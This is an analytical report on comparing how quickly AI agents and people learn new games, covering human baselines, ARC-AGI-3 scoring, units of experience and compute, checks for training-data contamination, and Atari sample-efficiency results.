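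Some of these people could probably have done better if they had kept going. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, though the limit was 20, and $5 isn't much of an incentive for someone who is already getting more than $115. An AI model doesn't get bored in the same way, so persistence may explain part of any difference in completion rates.

The foundation's baseline avoids this problem. It was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median, partly because it had found a level on which one unlucky early choice could spoil a player's count. But the median includes only people who completed the level, and many of the weaker players have dropped out by the later levels. On the last level of bp35, the baseline comes from two people.

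ARC Prize therefore compares GPT-6 Astra with the median person among those who were good enough to get through. That makes Astra's result more impressive, because a typical member of the public would be easier to match.

Points-based games don't have this difficulty, because people who do badly still get a score. *AI GameStore* (2026) presents a benchmark of simple versions of popular human games. Its baseline is the median score of everyone who played each game. There were 106 participants in total, according to *VISTA* (2026).

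### Does a childhood count as training?

Everyone in these experiments had years of experience of the world before seeing the game. Researchers disagree about how much of people's speed this explains.

Some think that people learn more from the same data. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train self-driving systems on billions of miles. If the teenager's childhood explained the whole difference, a developer could take an existing learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with plenty of books and videos, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Nobody has done this, though it would be much easier than what self-driving companies do now. Childhood experience also doesn't easily explain why people born blind, who take in far less sensory data than sighted people, are just as intelligent.

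Others object that such comparisons leave out childhood and evolution, a point Cotra largely accepted for StarCraft. On this view, people seem to learn fast mostly because they are already well prepared. As for the driving example, they reply that the necessary training might be possible but too expensive, or that the resulting model might be too big to run in a car.

Whether people or an agent learned a game from less experience can depend on what counts as experience. In Frostbite, people took at most 15 minutes to beat a score that the agent reached after 920 hours, less than a three-thousandth of its practice time. But a 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours. If all of that counts as training for Frostbite, the person has had about 127 times as much experience as the agent.

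Neither figure is fair. The same childhood also prepares a person to cook, drive and play every other game, so counting all of it as training for Frostbite makes no sense, but leaving it out completely is just as arbitrary.

The milestone doesn't require settling the dispute over why people learn new games quickly, since the agent may have any prior training as long as it hasn't encountered the game. The dispute matters more for forecasting. If people are fast mainly because of what they already know, developers may be able to catch up by training models on more, and more varied, data, but that may not be enough if people have a better way of learning.

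The platform-game experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn a new game quickly. Hiding the visual clues made people about 11 times slower, but most of these changes to the game had no effect on an agent that started without knowing what the clues meant.

But it doesn't show that knowledge explains the whole gap. Dubey and colleagues also tried a simpler platform game, which people finished in just under a minute with about 3,000 action inputs, while the RL agent needed about 4 million. If people made inputs at the same rate in the harder game, 20 minutes would come to about 60,000. So people without any of the visual clues would still have needed over 60 times fewer inputs in the harder game than the agent needed in the simpler one.

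The rest might come from a better way of learning or from knowledge that the experiment left intact. Players still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show whether the knowledge came from evolution, childhood or other video games, though Dubey and colleagues point out that babies seem to acquire the most useful kinds first.

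Another way to test the idea is to give an agent some of this knowledge. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA, starts with concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, which people generally completed within 1,000 actions. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games, and better than people's on about two thirds. The improved DQN, which had no such knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games.

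EMPA had help that no person gets, so its result supports the preparation view less strongly than it seems to. It received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. It also expressed its guesses about the rules in the programming language the designers had used to write the games, so the true rules were always among the enormous number it could choose from.

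The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 are better evidence, because GPT-6 Astra is a general model. They suggest that broad training can prepare an AI to learn short puzzle games as efficiently as people do, but they leave open whether it can do the same for driving.

### Rules for a human baseline

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning has lacked a standard way to measure people for these comparisons. The experiments above suggest some rules for measuring them in games.

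The players should be members of the public who have never seen the game. An unreleased game guarantees this. With a published game, researchers have to ask players whether they have seen it and rely on their memories. Pay should depend enough on performance that players don't quit after a few minutes.

Ten players per game is too few to estimate a median precisely. This assumes that the people who finish a level are a random sample of everyone who could. If only two finish, there is a 50% chance that the true median lies outside their range. With ten finishers, we can be 98% confident that it lies between the second-fastest and the second-slowest, but that range is often very wide. With forty, there is a 96% chance that it lies between the 14th-fastest and the 27th-fastest. At the 42% success rate of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, about 95 recruits are needed per game for forty to finish. Errors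 on single levels partly cancel out in an average over many games, so a benchmark's total score is more reliable than any one level's baseline.

Practice should last as long as the learning time in the claim being tested, and the software should record it from the first action. People's and agents' scores should be summarized the same way, so that nobody compares one side's best result with the other's average. The published report should also state the time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, mostly for AI models that answer questions about images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people.

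None of the experiments described here provides a human learning curve for several hours of play. Cotra's argument was about skills that take that long to learn, so anyone who wants to test an AI on a long commercial game will probably have to measure how fast people learn it first.

The median player is the right comparison for a claim that an AI learns about as fast as a person, while the best player is useful for a claim that it learns faster than anyone. Reports should give the spread across players alongside either figure. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the whole distribution of human responses when judging whether an AI behaves like people.

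The median should also include everyone who tried, with those who gave up ranked below those who finished. By that rule, the median person doesn't finish 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

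## Choosing a unit: frames, actions, hours or computation

Whether an AI learns a new game as fast as a person depends on the unit of measurement. By ARC Prize's figures, GPT-6 Astra finished the levels of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as the median person. But the same run cost about $315 a game, roughly 24 times the $13 or so that people received for each game they tried.

Whatever the unit, the comparison has the same form:

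relative speed = experience a person needs to reach some level of play ÷ experience the agent needs to reach it

The agent is faster if the result is above 1.

### Frames, actions and game time

A frame is one image drawn by the game. If a game draws 60 frames a second and an agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, an hour of play is 216,000 frames but only 54,000 actions. "100,000 steps" of practice in a paper would then be about 28 minutes if a step is a frame, and nearly two hours if it is an action.

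Frames work well for comparing agents on the same arcade game but are nearly useless for turn-based puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, a single move can set off an animation of many frames, so a frame count would partly measure how much animation the designers drew.

When speed is measured in actions, an agent's relative speed is the number of actions a person takes divided by the number the agent takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts every command that affects the game, but not reasoning or tool calls. Restarting a level counts as one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). So does clicking on one of the grid's 4,096 cells, although choosing a cell involves far more options than choosing an arrow key.

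*ARC-AGI-3* uses a single count of actions to represent the resources an intelligent system might save, including data, time, computation and risk, and calls this an "opinionated decision". One advantage of counting actions is that it exposes blind search. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview contest, took 255,964 actions to finish 18 levels, or about 14,000 per level.

The drawback of counting actions is that it leaves out the computation a model does between them. When *VISTA* gave GPT-5.6 Sol the game screens as text instead of images, the model scored about as well and took only slightly more actions, but it used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. (A token is a small piece of text or image that a model reads or writes.)

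People also had little reason to save actions. Their bonus depended only on solving games, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Some of Astra's lead may come from people's incentives rather than from faster learning.

Game time is the number of hours that pass on the game's own clock, calculated by dividing the number of frames by the frame rate. It is the obvious unit for a shooter or a racing game, but it doesn't apply to a turn-based puzzle, which has no such clock. It also requires the game to keep running while the agent thinks. Otherwise, an agent could spend a minute on every decision and still log the same hour as a person who had a fraction of a second.

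### Wall-clock time and money

Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish, and it depends heavily on the equipment. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), a developer can run the games at more than 2,000 frames a second. At one frame per action, the game software could process all of StochasticGoose's moves in about two minutes, not counting the agent's own calculations, so the agent would appear to learn very quickly by this measure.

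Wall-clock time also depends on the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and found that it finished about 3.7 times faster with the one that preserved Astra's earlier reasoning between requests. Still, wall-clock time is what matters to a user waiting for an agent to learn a job.

A comparison in money is between the person's pay and the price of running the model. ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by a person's brain is a closer match to what an AI uses than the person's fee. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the brain's energy costs 0.067 cents per game, which would make Astra nearly half a million times as expensive. But Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and staff, so comparing it with the brain's energy alone isn't fair either.

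More reasoning can lower the total cost of a run. In the more basic harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at maximum effort, probably because a model that has figured out a game needs fewer turns to finish it.

### The human-normalised score

ARC-AGI-3 fixes the level of play and compares how many actions each player needed to get there. Atari researchers usually work the other way round and compare how well the agent and the person play after their practice. They use the human-normalised score:

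human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random) × 100%

Suppose random play earns 1,000 points in a game, a person earns 3,000 and an agent earns 1,500. The agent's human-normalised score is its gain over random play divided by the person's gain, which is 500 ÷ 2,000, or 25%. Dividing 1,500 by 3,000 would give 50%, but that would credit the agent with the 1,000 points that random play earns.

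The formula doesn't account for how much experience the agent had. An agent can score 100% after two hours of play or after the 38 days DQN had, so the score measures learning speed only if the agent and the person had the same amount of practice.

Averaging over many games causes another problem, because one very high score can dominate the mean. If an agent scores 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 4,800% on five games, its mean is 1,000% and its median is 60%. Judged by the mean, the agent is ten times as good as a person, although it scored lower than the person on four of the five games. A score like 4,800% can occur because the agent never dies, as in Atlantis, or because the person did barely better than random play, which makes the score's denominator tiny.

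The median has the opposite weakness. This agent could drop to zero on its two worst games and its median would still be 60%.

As a compromise, AI GameStore sets the median person's score on each game at 100 and takes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), according to *VISTA*. This reduces the effect of one very high score but doesn't remove it. The five scores above still have a geometric mean of 113%, and a single zero would make the mean zero. It is safer to publish the score for every game, along with the share of games on which the agent matched people.

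### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) starts with each level separately. If the human baseline for level l is hₗ actions and the agent finishes it in aₗ, then

level score = min(1.15, (hₗ ÷ aₗ)²)

An unfinished level scores 0. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 100 gets (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%, and an agent that needs 20 gets 25%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought that giving 50% for twice the actions was too generous. An agent that finishes every level in twice the human number of actions therefore gets an RHAE of 25%, so that score doesn't mean that it learns at a quarter of human speed.

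The levels of a game are then combined in a weighted average:

game score = min(C, (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n))

Here sₗ is the score on level l, and C is the share of the total weight on finished levels. Later levels have more weight because the first is a tutorial, which random play sometimes solves. The overall RHAE is the unweighted average of the game scores.

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels in half the human number of actions, takes twice the human number on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its first four levels score 1.15 each, because (2 ÷ 1)² = 4 is over the cap, and the fifth scores 0.25. The game score is (1.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 5) ÷ 21, or 61%. Because the agent didn't finish the sixth level, it could not have scored more than 15 ÷ 21, or 71%, however fast it had been on the fifth.

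ARC Prize's rules allow a level score of at most 1.15. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that writes programs to model each game, gives a formula that squares the ratio before applying the cap. Capping the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it would allow a level score of 1.32.

The extra 15% makes a perfect score a little easier than matching the median person on every level, which is how ARC Prize describes 100%. For example, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first five levels of a six-level game can take 25% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100% for the game.

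### How the human reference changed

ARC Prize at first used the second-best player as its baseline to exclude one exceptional performance but keep a strong human standard, and it capped scores at 1.0. Critics objected that the second-best of about ten players is hardly typical. If a typical person finishes 60% of the levels and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, they score roughly 0.6 × (1 ÷ 1.5)², or 27%. An AI that learned exactly as well as that person would have seemed far below human level.

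On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap to 1.15. With an even number of players, the rules use the slower of the two in the middle. ARC Prize cited the problem of unlucky early choices and the fact that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still fell short of 100%. These reasons were narrower than the critics' complaint.

The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. An easier baseline doesn't help a model on levels it can't finish, but it greatly raises the score of a model that finishes every level at close to human speed. If the median is 1.5 times the second-best count, a model's score on a level can be up to 2.25 times as high.

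| Version | Human reference | Level score | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, August 2025 | Preliminary results from human testing | Based on the ratio of actions, with no squaring described | StochasticGoose, 12.58% |
| Launch, March 2026 | Second-best player | Squared, at most 100% | Frontier models, 0.00% to 0.37% |
| Since 14 April 2026 | Median of those who finished the level | Squared, at most 115% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%; Claude Opus 5, 30.2%; GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% by harness |

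The preview score comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) and can't be compared directly with the others. The scores in the last two rows are for games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. *VISTA* reports 100%, also under the April rules, but on the 25 public games, which are easier.

Forum user momom2 argues in *momom2's shortform* that the revised RHAE is informative mainly near human level, because squaring and the extra weight on hard levels push slower agents' scores towards zero, while the caps hide how far ahead faster agents are. This is a fair criticism of RHAE as a way to track progress, and publishing the raw action counts as well would remedy it.

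But squaring probably doesn't explain the scores below 1% in March. ARC Prize stops an agent on a level once it has used five times the human number of actions. If that limit uses the same baseline as the score, an agent gets at least (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%, on any level it finishes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model at launch with 0.37%, would then have finished levels carrying at most about 9% of the total weight. It was mostly failing to finish levels rather than finishing them slowly. The limit also means that an agent that needs ten times the human number of actions would get 0% in an official run, instead of the 1% the formula gives.

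### Comparing computation

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (August 2026), Cotra discussed Anthropic's model Fable, which had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. She thought this wasn't very far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need. But she suggested that the fairest comparison is probably how much computation the child and the AI use to reach the same performance, a unit that counts thinking.

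She put the child's brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a frontier model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the child also takes 50 hours, then

child's computation = 10¹⁵ × 50 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

tokens for the same computation = (1.8 × 10²⁰) ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 450 million

This works out at 2,500 tokens for every second of the child's play. Cotra concluded that the model seemed significantly more efficient than the child at learning the game, but she didn't give its token count. The result depends on whether one counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. A model that writes 100 tokens a second for 50 hours produces 18 million, or 4% of the child's computation. If it also takes 10,000 turns and reads 100,000 tokens of notes and history on each, it processes another billion, more than twice the child's computation.

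Much of that rereading may take very little computation, because providers can store and reuse the calculations for text the model has already read. How much they reuse varies. In preliminary tests for *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, runs through a paid developer key reused far less than runs through a subscription. A fair count therefore has to separate newly processed tokens from those whose calculations were reused.

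The same method gives a result less favorable to AI for short puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol used 30.7 million tokens per game in *VISTA*, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at Cotra's rate. A person who solves a game in 8.1 minutes, the median for successful attempts in ARC Prize's tests, uses about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The model used about 25 times as much computation as the person, unless most of its tokens were stored ones.

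The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain because nobody can count its operations directly. If the true number were 10¹³ FLOP per second, the break-even point for Pokémon would fall from 450 million tokens to 4.5 million, and if it were 10¹⁷, the break-even point would rise to 45 billion.

Cotra's comparison also leaves out the computation used before the game began. A ten-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much as in the 50 hours of Pokémon. If training the model took 10²⁵ FLOP, the model has used over 50 times as much computation in total as the child. However, a developer can run any number of copies of a model after training it once, while each child has to learn separately.

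A more basic problem with using computation for the milestone is that an agent could meet it with far more practice than a person gets. A small RL agent that needed only 10⁹ FLOP per decision, including learning, could make 7.2 billion decisions with the computation a brain uses in two hours. At 15 decisions a second, that is about 15 years of play. Judged by computation alone, the agent would still count as learning as fast as a person with two hours of practice.

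### Which unit to use

The milestone is about learning from little experience, so it needs a unit of experience, which should be actions for turn-based games and game time for real-time ones. Frames are good enough for comparing RL agents on the same game, as long as everyone counts them the same way.

Money and wall-clock time, counting failed attempts, are the right measures for judging whether an employer would use an agent that learns on the job. Computation is better suited to asking whether AI systems have become as efficient as brains at turning computation into skill, a question closer to Cotra's older work on timelines. In that case, the total has to include the computation used in training, or at least be reported alongside it.

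An agent can take fewer actions by thinking more, so a claim that it has reached the milestone should include the agent's token count and elapsed time as well as its number of actions or hours of play.

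## Choosing games that are new to the agent

None of these units means much if the agent already knew the game. In her 2025 exchange with Narayanan in Asterisk, Cotra complained that outsiders can't easily rule this out. To test whether a model transfers its training to something different, they need to know what it trained on, and AI companies don't tell them. So when a model quickly does well at a game, it may have worked the game out, or its training data may have included a guide to it.

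A program can get a perfect score without learning anything. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize has released one that scores 100% on every public game in the benchmark by replaying moves that people made.

### Degrees of novelty

A game can be new to an agent in several ways, and quick success means more in some cases than in others.

| What is new | Example | What quick success would show |
|---|---|---|
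| The level | An unseen stage of Sonic the Hedgehog | The agent learned to play Sonic and didn't just memorise routes |
| The game, in a known genre | A second platformer | It can find out one game's particular rules, with a lot of help from the genre's conventions |
| The genre | A first shooter, after platformers and adventures | It learned things that are useful across games, such as how to explore |
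| The rules and the images | An abstract puzzle with no familiar objects | It can work out goals and rules with little help from guides or recognisable pictures |

A game's place in this table depends on the agent, since a language model may have learned a lot about a genre from guides without having played it.

A game's rules and images can also change separately. Chess with the pieces redrawn as vegetables looks new, but a chess player who recognizes the game has nothing to learn. A game set in an ordinary office can look familiar but have rules that nobody would guess.

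ARC-AGI-3 treats two of its games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, the games are too similar if the separate solutions take 400 lines each and a joint one takes 350. This check is practical and sensible within a benchmark, but it can't compare a game with whatever a developer used in training.

### Unseen levels of Sonic

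RL researchers used to test agents without even the mildest kind of novelty. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained that the field tended to "train on the test set", reporting scores on the same games that the agents had practised. To test agents on unfamiliar levels, they held out 11 of 58 levels from three Sonic games. Developers could train an agent on the other 47 for as long as they liked. The agent then got a million timesteps on each held-out level, about 18.5 hours of play. Its score was its average over the whole period, on a scale where reaching the end of the level earned 9,000 points and finishing quickly earned up to 1,000 more.

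Four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each held-out level for one hour. Their average score was 7,438. The best agent averaged 3,128, or 42% of the human score, although it had more than 18 times as long on each level.

That agent used a standard RL algorithm called PPO. Practice on the 47 training levels roughly doubled its score, from 1,489 to 3,128, so some of what it learned transferred. But Rainbow, a different algorithm, scored 2,749 without that practice and only 2,969 with it.

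Nichol and colleagues also wrote a simple script that didn't use the screen images. It ran to the right, jumped at random, and repeated the button presses that had earned the most points more and more often. It scored 1,904, better than PPO did without earlier practice. So an agent can still memorise a held-out level if it gets 18 hours to play it.

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) turned the benchmark into a public competition, and 229 teams submitted agents. For two months, teams could see their scores and watch videos of their agents on five test levels, so they could have tuned the agents to those levels. The final ranking used 11 new levels by skilled designers. The order of the leading teams changed only a little, which suggests that tuning to the five test levels hadn't helped much.

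The winner scored 4,692, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's PPO agent. The runner-up scored 4,446 with an agent that learned each level from scratch, and its team found that training on other levels made the agent worse. People scored 7,438 in the earlier study, but they played different levels, so the comparison shows only roughly how far the winner was behind them. Even so, in 2018, experience of other Sonic levels clearly helped RL agents much less than it helped people.

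### How many levels are enough

Perhaps 47 levels were too few. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* with Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which software generates the levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on levels they hadn't seen.

With small training sets, the agents nearly always did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Because such large experiments need a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, at which point agents are just beginning to generalise.

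Cobbe and colleagues also showed how misleading a fixed set of levels can be. In one experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent went back to the first whenever it failed, which is roughly how Atari agents train. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be learning to play. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked outside the fixed sequence.

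RL agents trained on enough generated levels can match people on new levels. Obstacle Tower is a 3D game in which the player climbs through a randomly generated tower. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge Winners and Open Source Release* reports that the best contest entry climbed an average of nearly 20 floors in towers it had never seen, about as many as experienced players. People who had never played video games averaged 15.

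Procgen's test and the tower contest are still a long way from the milestone. Both measured how well an agent played new levels of a game it had practised heavily, rather than how fast it would learn a different game.

### Was the model remembering a guide?

The developers of an RL agent at least know which levels it has played. A language model may have read walkthroughs of almost any well-known game, and sometimes this is obvious. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that has since been updated, tested GPT-6 Astra on 54 text adventures written for people. On the model's first turn in Zork I, its reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough".

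Astra earned 66.9% of the available points within 500 steps, while a player following walkthroughs would have earned 95.8%. Cui and colleagues think it beat earlier models mainly because it could return to a remembered plan after something went wrong. That ability is useful, but it is little evidence of whether Astra could have learned the games by playing them.

Researchers can look for such knowledge by quizzing the model before it plays. The results can be hard to interpret, because a model that knows more about a game doesn't necessarily play it better. *FlashAdventure* (2025) describes a ten-question quiz on adventure games in which GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge on three questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none, yet Claude played better. For *lmgame-Bench* (2025), researchers asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros. in order. A few models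 did moderately well, but they weren't consistently the ones that played best.

A quiz is more informative if it compares similar games, some famous and some obscure. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two official Pokémon games, Red and Crystal, and two fan-made ones, Brown and Prism. The fan-made games are modified versions of official ones, so they look and control much the same but have new maps and stories. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all 200 questions about the official games but 29% of those about the fan-made ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 95% on the official games and 12% on the fan-made ones.

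The same researchers had an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash play Red and Brown with the same harness. On the first screen of Red, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town, a trick it could only have known from its training. It soon got its first Pokémon, beat its rival and reached the next city. In Brown, it wandered around the houses of the first town and never got out of the town.

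Memory may not explain all of this striking contrast. Brown's opening may be harder, because the player has to walk to a neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon. Timing human newcomers on both games would show how much harder it is. Flash is also Google's cheaper line of models, and a stronger model might have explored more.

### Renaming, redrawing and changing the rules

Other researchers have disguised a known game to see whether models play it worse. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), one disguise for tic-tac-toe uses a magic square, a grid of the numbers 1 to 9 in which every line adds up to 15:

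| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Tic-tac-toe can be disguised as a game in which two players take turns picking numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The models played this version about as well as the ordinary game, so they didn't depend on the usual wording. But their reasoning showed that they often recognised tic-tac-toe from the rules, so they may still have relied on strategies they remembered.

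*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested whether four models could work out legal moves and later positions from the formal rules of 35 games. Replacing the names in the rules with placeholders, unrelated words or random strings reduced the models' accuracy only mildly. This is good evidence that the models can follow unfamiliar rules, but it isn't evidence that they can learn a game by playing it, because they were given the rules.

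Pictures seem to matter more than names. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) used a vision-language model to pick out the moments of play that an RL agent should study most. The researchers then altered only the images given to the model, for instance by drawing keys as lava or covering objects with abstract patterns. Its selections became less useful, much as people slowed down when Dubey and colleagues hid the objects in their platform game. A fair test with altered images therefore needs a new human baseline.

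Changing the rules is the most direct approach, because a model that relies on memory will then do the wrong thing. *ADAM* (2024) changed the recipes for making items in Minecraft so that what models had read about them no longer applied. But the rest of the game stayed the same, so success shows only that the agent learned the new recipes.

### Games written for the test

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learn2Play Bench* and wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, and plays five rounds, or ten in the hardest games.

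| Player | Best round | Average round | Points gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |

The best human player reached a higher peak score and improved faster, but both models had better average scores. Since Li and colleagues chose these people for their high scores, a typical person would presumably do worse. These results are fairly strong evidence that the leading models can learn short text games about as fast as people, even when common sense is misleading.

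They also ran some models with and without a memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 11.4 points higher in later rounds than in early ones when it had a full record of the previous rounds, but 5.1 points lower when it had no memory of them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gained 16.9 points with memory and 0.3 without.

This comparison partly addresses Cotra's complaint, because researchers can run it without knowing what a model was trained on. If an agent improves only when it can remember earlier rounds, it must be using that experience. But the experience might just help it recognise a game it has read about, so the game still has to be new to the agent.

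### How each safeguard can fail

Benchmark organisers can keep their test games private, as ARC Prize does with 110 of the games in ARC-AGI-3. This stops developers from training on those exact games. But to test a commercial model, the organisers usually have to send the games to the company's servers, where they might leak.

A bigger problem is that developers can train on puzzles similar to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a developer has a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of numbers, translated the numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This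 shows that the model had seen ARC data, but it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles alone.

An agent that practises on 10,000 levels from a Procgen generator can play the next level well without learning anything new during the test. Its score on games similar to those it trained on may therefore not reflect how fast it learns. To avoid this problem, ARC Prize made its private games different from its public ones.

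The milestone doesn't necessarily rule out training on similar games, since Cotra's thought experiment starts with a developer training an AI on many other games. But an agent trained on a million ARC-style puzzles, for example, already knows the genre, so its success on an unseen one is weaker evidence that it could learn a shooter.

Using a game released after training ended, such as Slay the Spire 2, avoids the problem of old walkthroughs. This works less well for a sequel, because guides to the first game may still apply. Demos and previews can also appear long before release, and an agent with web access can read new guides as soon as players post them. The next model may have trained on those guides, so the game may no longer be new to it.

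Newly written games have no guides at first, but good ones take a lot of work to write, so there are usually few of them. Once they are published, they can also end up in training data. Cui and colleagues still recommend them as the next step for text adventures, and this seems right as long as someone keeps writing more.

Generating games with software takes much less work. The games in *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), for example, are written in a special language that can describe a new set of rules in a few lines. But games from one generator tend to recombine the same parts, and a developer who has the generator can produce as many practice games as the examiner can produce test games.

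### A checklist for a claimed success

1. Find out when the agent's training ended, including any RL after it learned from text, and when the first demo, preview or guide to the game appeared.
2. Ask the developer for the most similar games in the training data, and whether it generated look-alikes. If it won't answer, assume that the genre was familiar.
3. Quiz the model about the game with web access turned off. Ask similar questions about a famous game in the same genre for comparison.
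4. Read the log of the first few minutes. If the agent acts on something the game hasn't yet shown it, it is probably remembering.
5. Find out who built the harness, whether they had seen the test games, and whether the agent could search the web while playing.
6. Check that the final games are different from the ones the developers used to tune the agent.
7. Run the agent again with its memory wiped between attempts. If it still does just as well, it didn't need the experience.
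8. Change an important rule without telling the agent, and time both the agent and some human newcomers on the new version. An agent that learns by playing should adapt about as quickly as they do.

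## Testing agents that learn a single game from nothing

An agent that starts every game with random weights doesn't need to be tested for knowledge of walkthroughs, because it has no prior knowledge. RL researchers have long used such agents to study sample efficiency, and have greatly improved it. In 2015, DQN needed about 925 hours of play per Atari game to roughly match a professional tester. By 2021, EfficientZero needed two hours. These agents still haven't reached the milestone, because they are far behind people on many games and nothing they learn in one game helps them with the next.

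### The Atari 100k test

Most of this research uses a benchmark called Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, so it sees 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game. The Atari tester practised for about as long. A human-normalised score (0% for random play, 100% for the tester) therefore compares how well the agent and one professional play after similar amounts of practice.

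The algorithm and its settings stay the same across games, but the agent trains a new network for each one. The games, which don't include Montezuma's Revenge, are among the easier ones on the Atari. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that none of them requires advanced exploration or memory.

Even if the agent is new to the games, its designers know them and could tune the algorithm to suit those 26. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, checked for this by running their agent, BBF, on 29 other Atari games. It did considerably worse on them. But so did DQN, which is older than the benchmark, and the techniques that had helped BBF on the original games generally helped even more on the new ones. The team also made the controls unreliable, so that a quarter of the time the game repeated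 the agent's previous action. This hardly affected the scores, so BBF wasn't just memorising sequences of button presses.

### From 925 hours to two

| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe, 2019 | 2 hours | 44% | 14% |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | 2 hours | 112% | 49% |
| BBF, 2023 | 2 hours | 225% | 92% |
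| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | 2 hours | 243% | 129% |
| TWISTER, 2025 | 2 hours | 162% | 77% |

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the tester on both the mean and the median after two hours. It outscored the tester on 14 of the 26 games. Its successor, presented in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), did so on 15.

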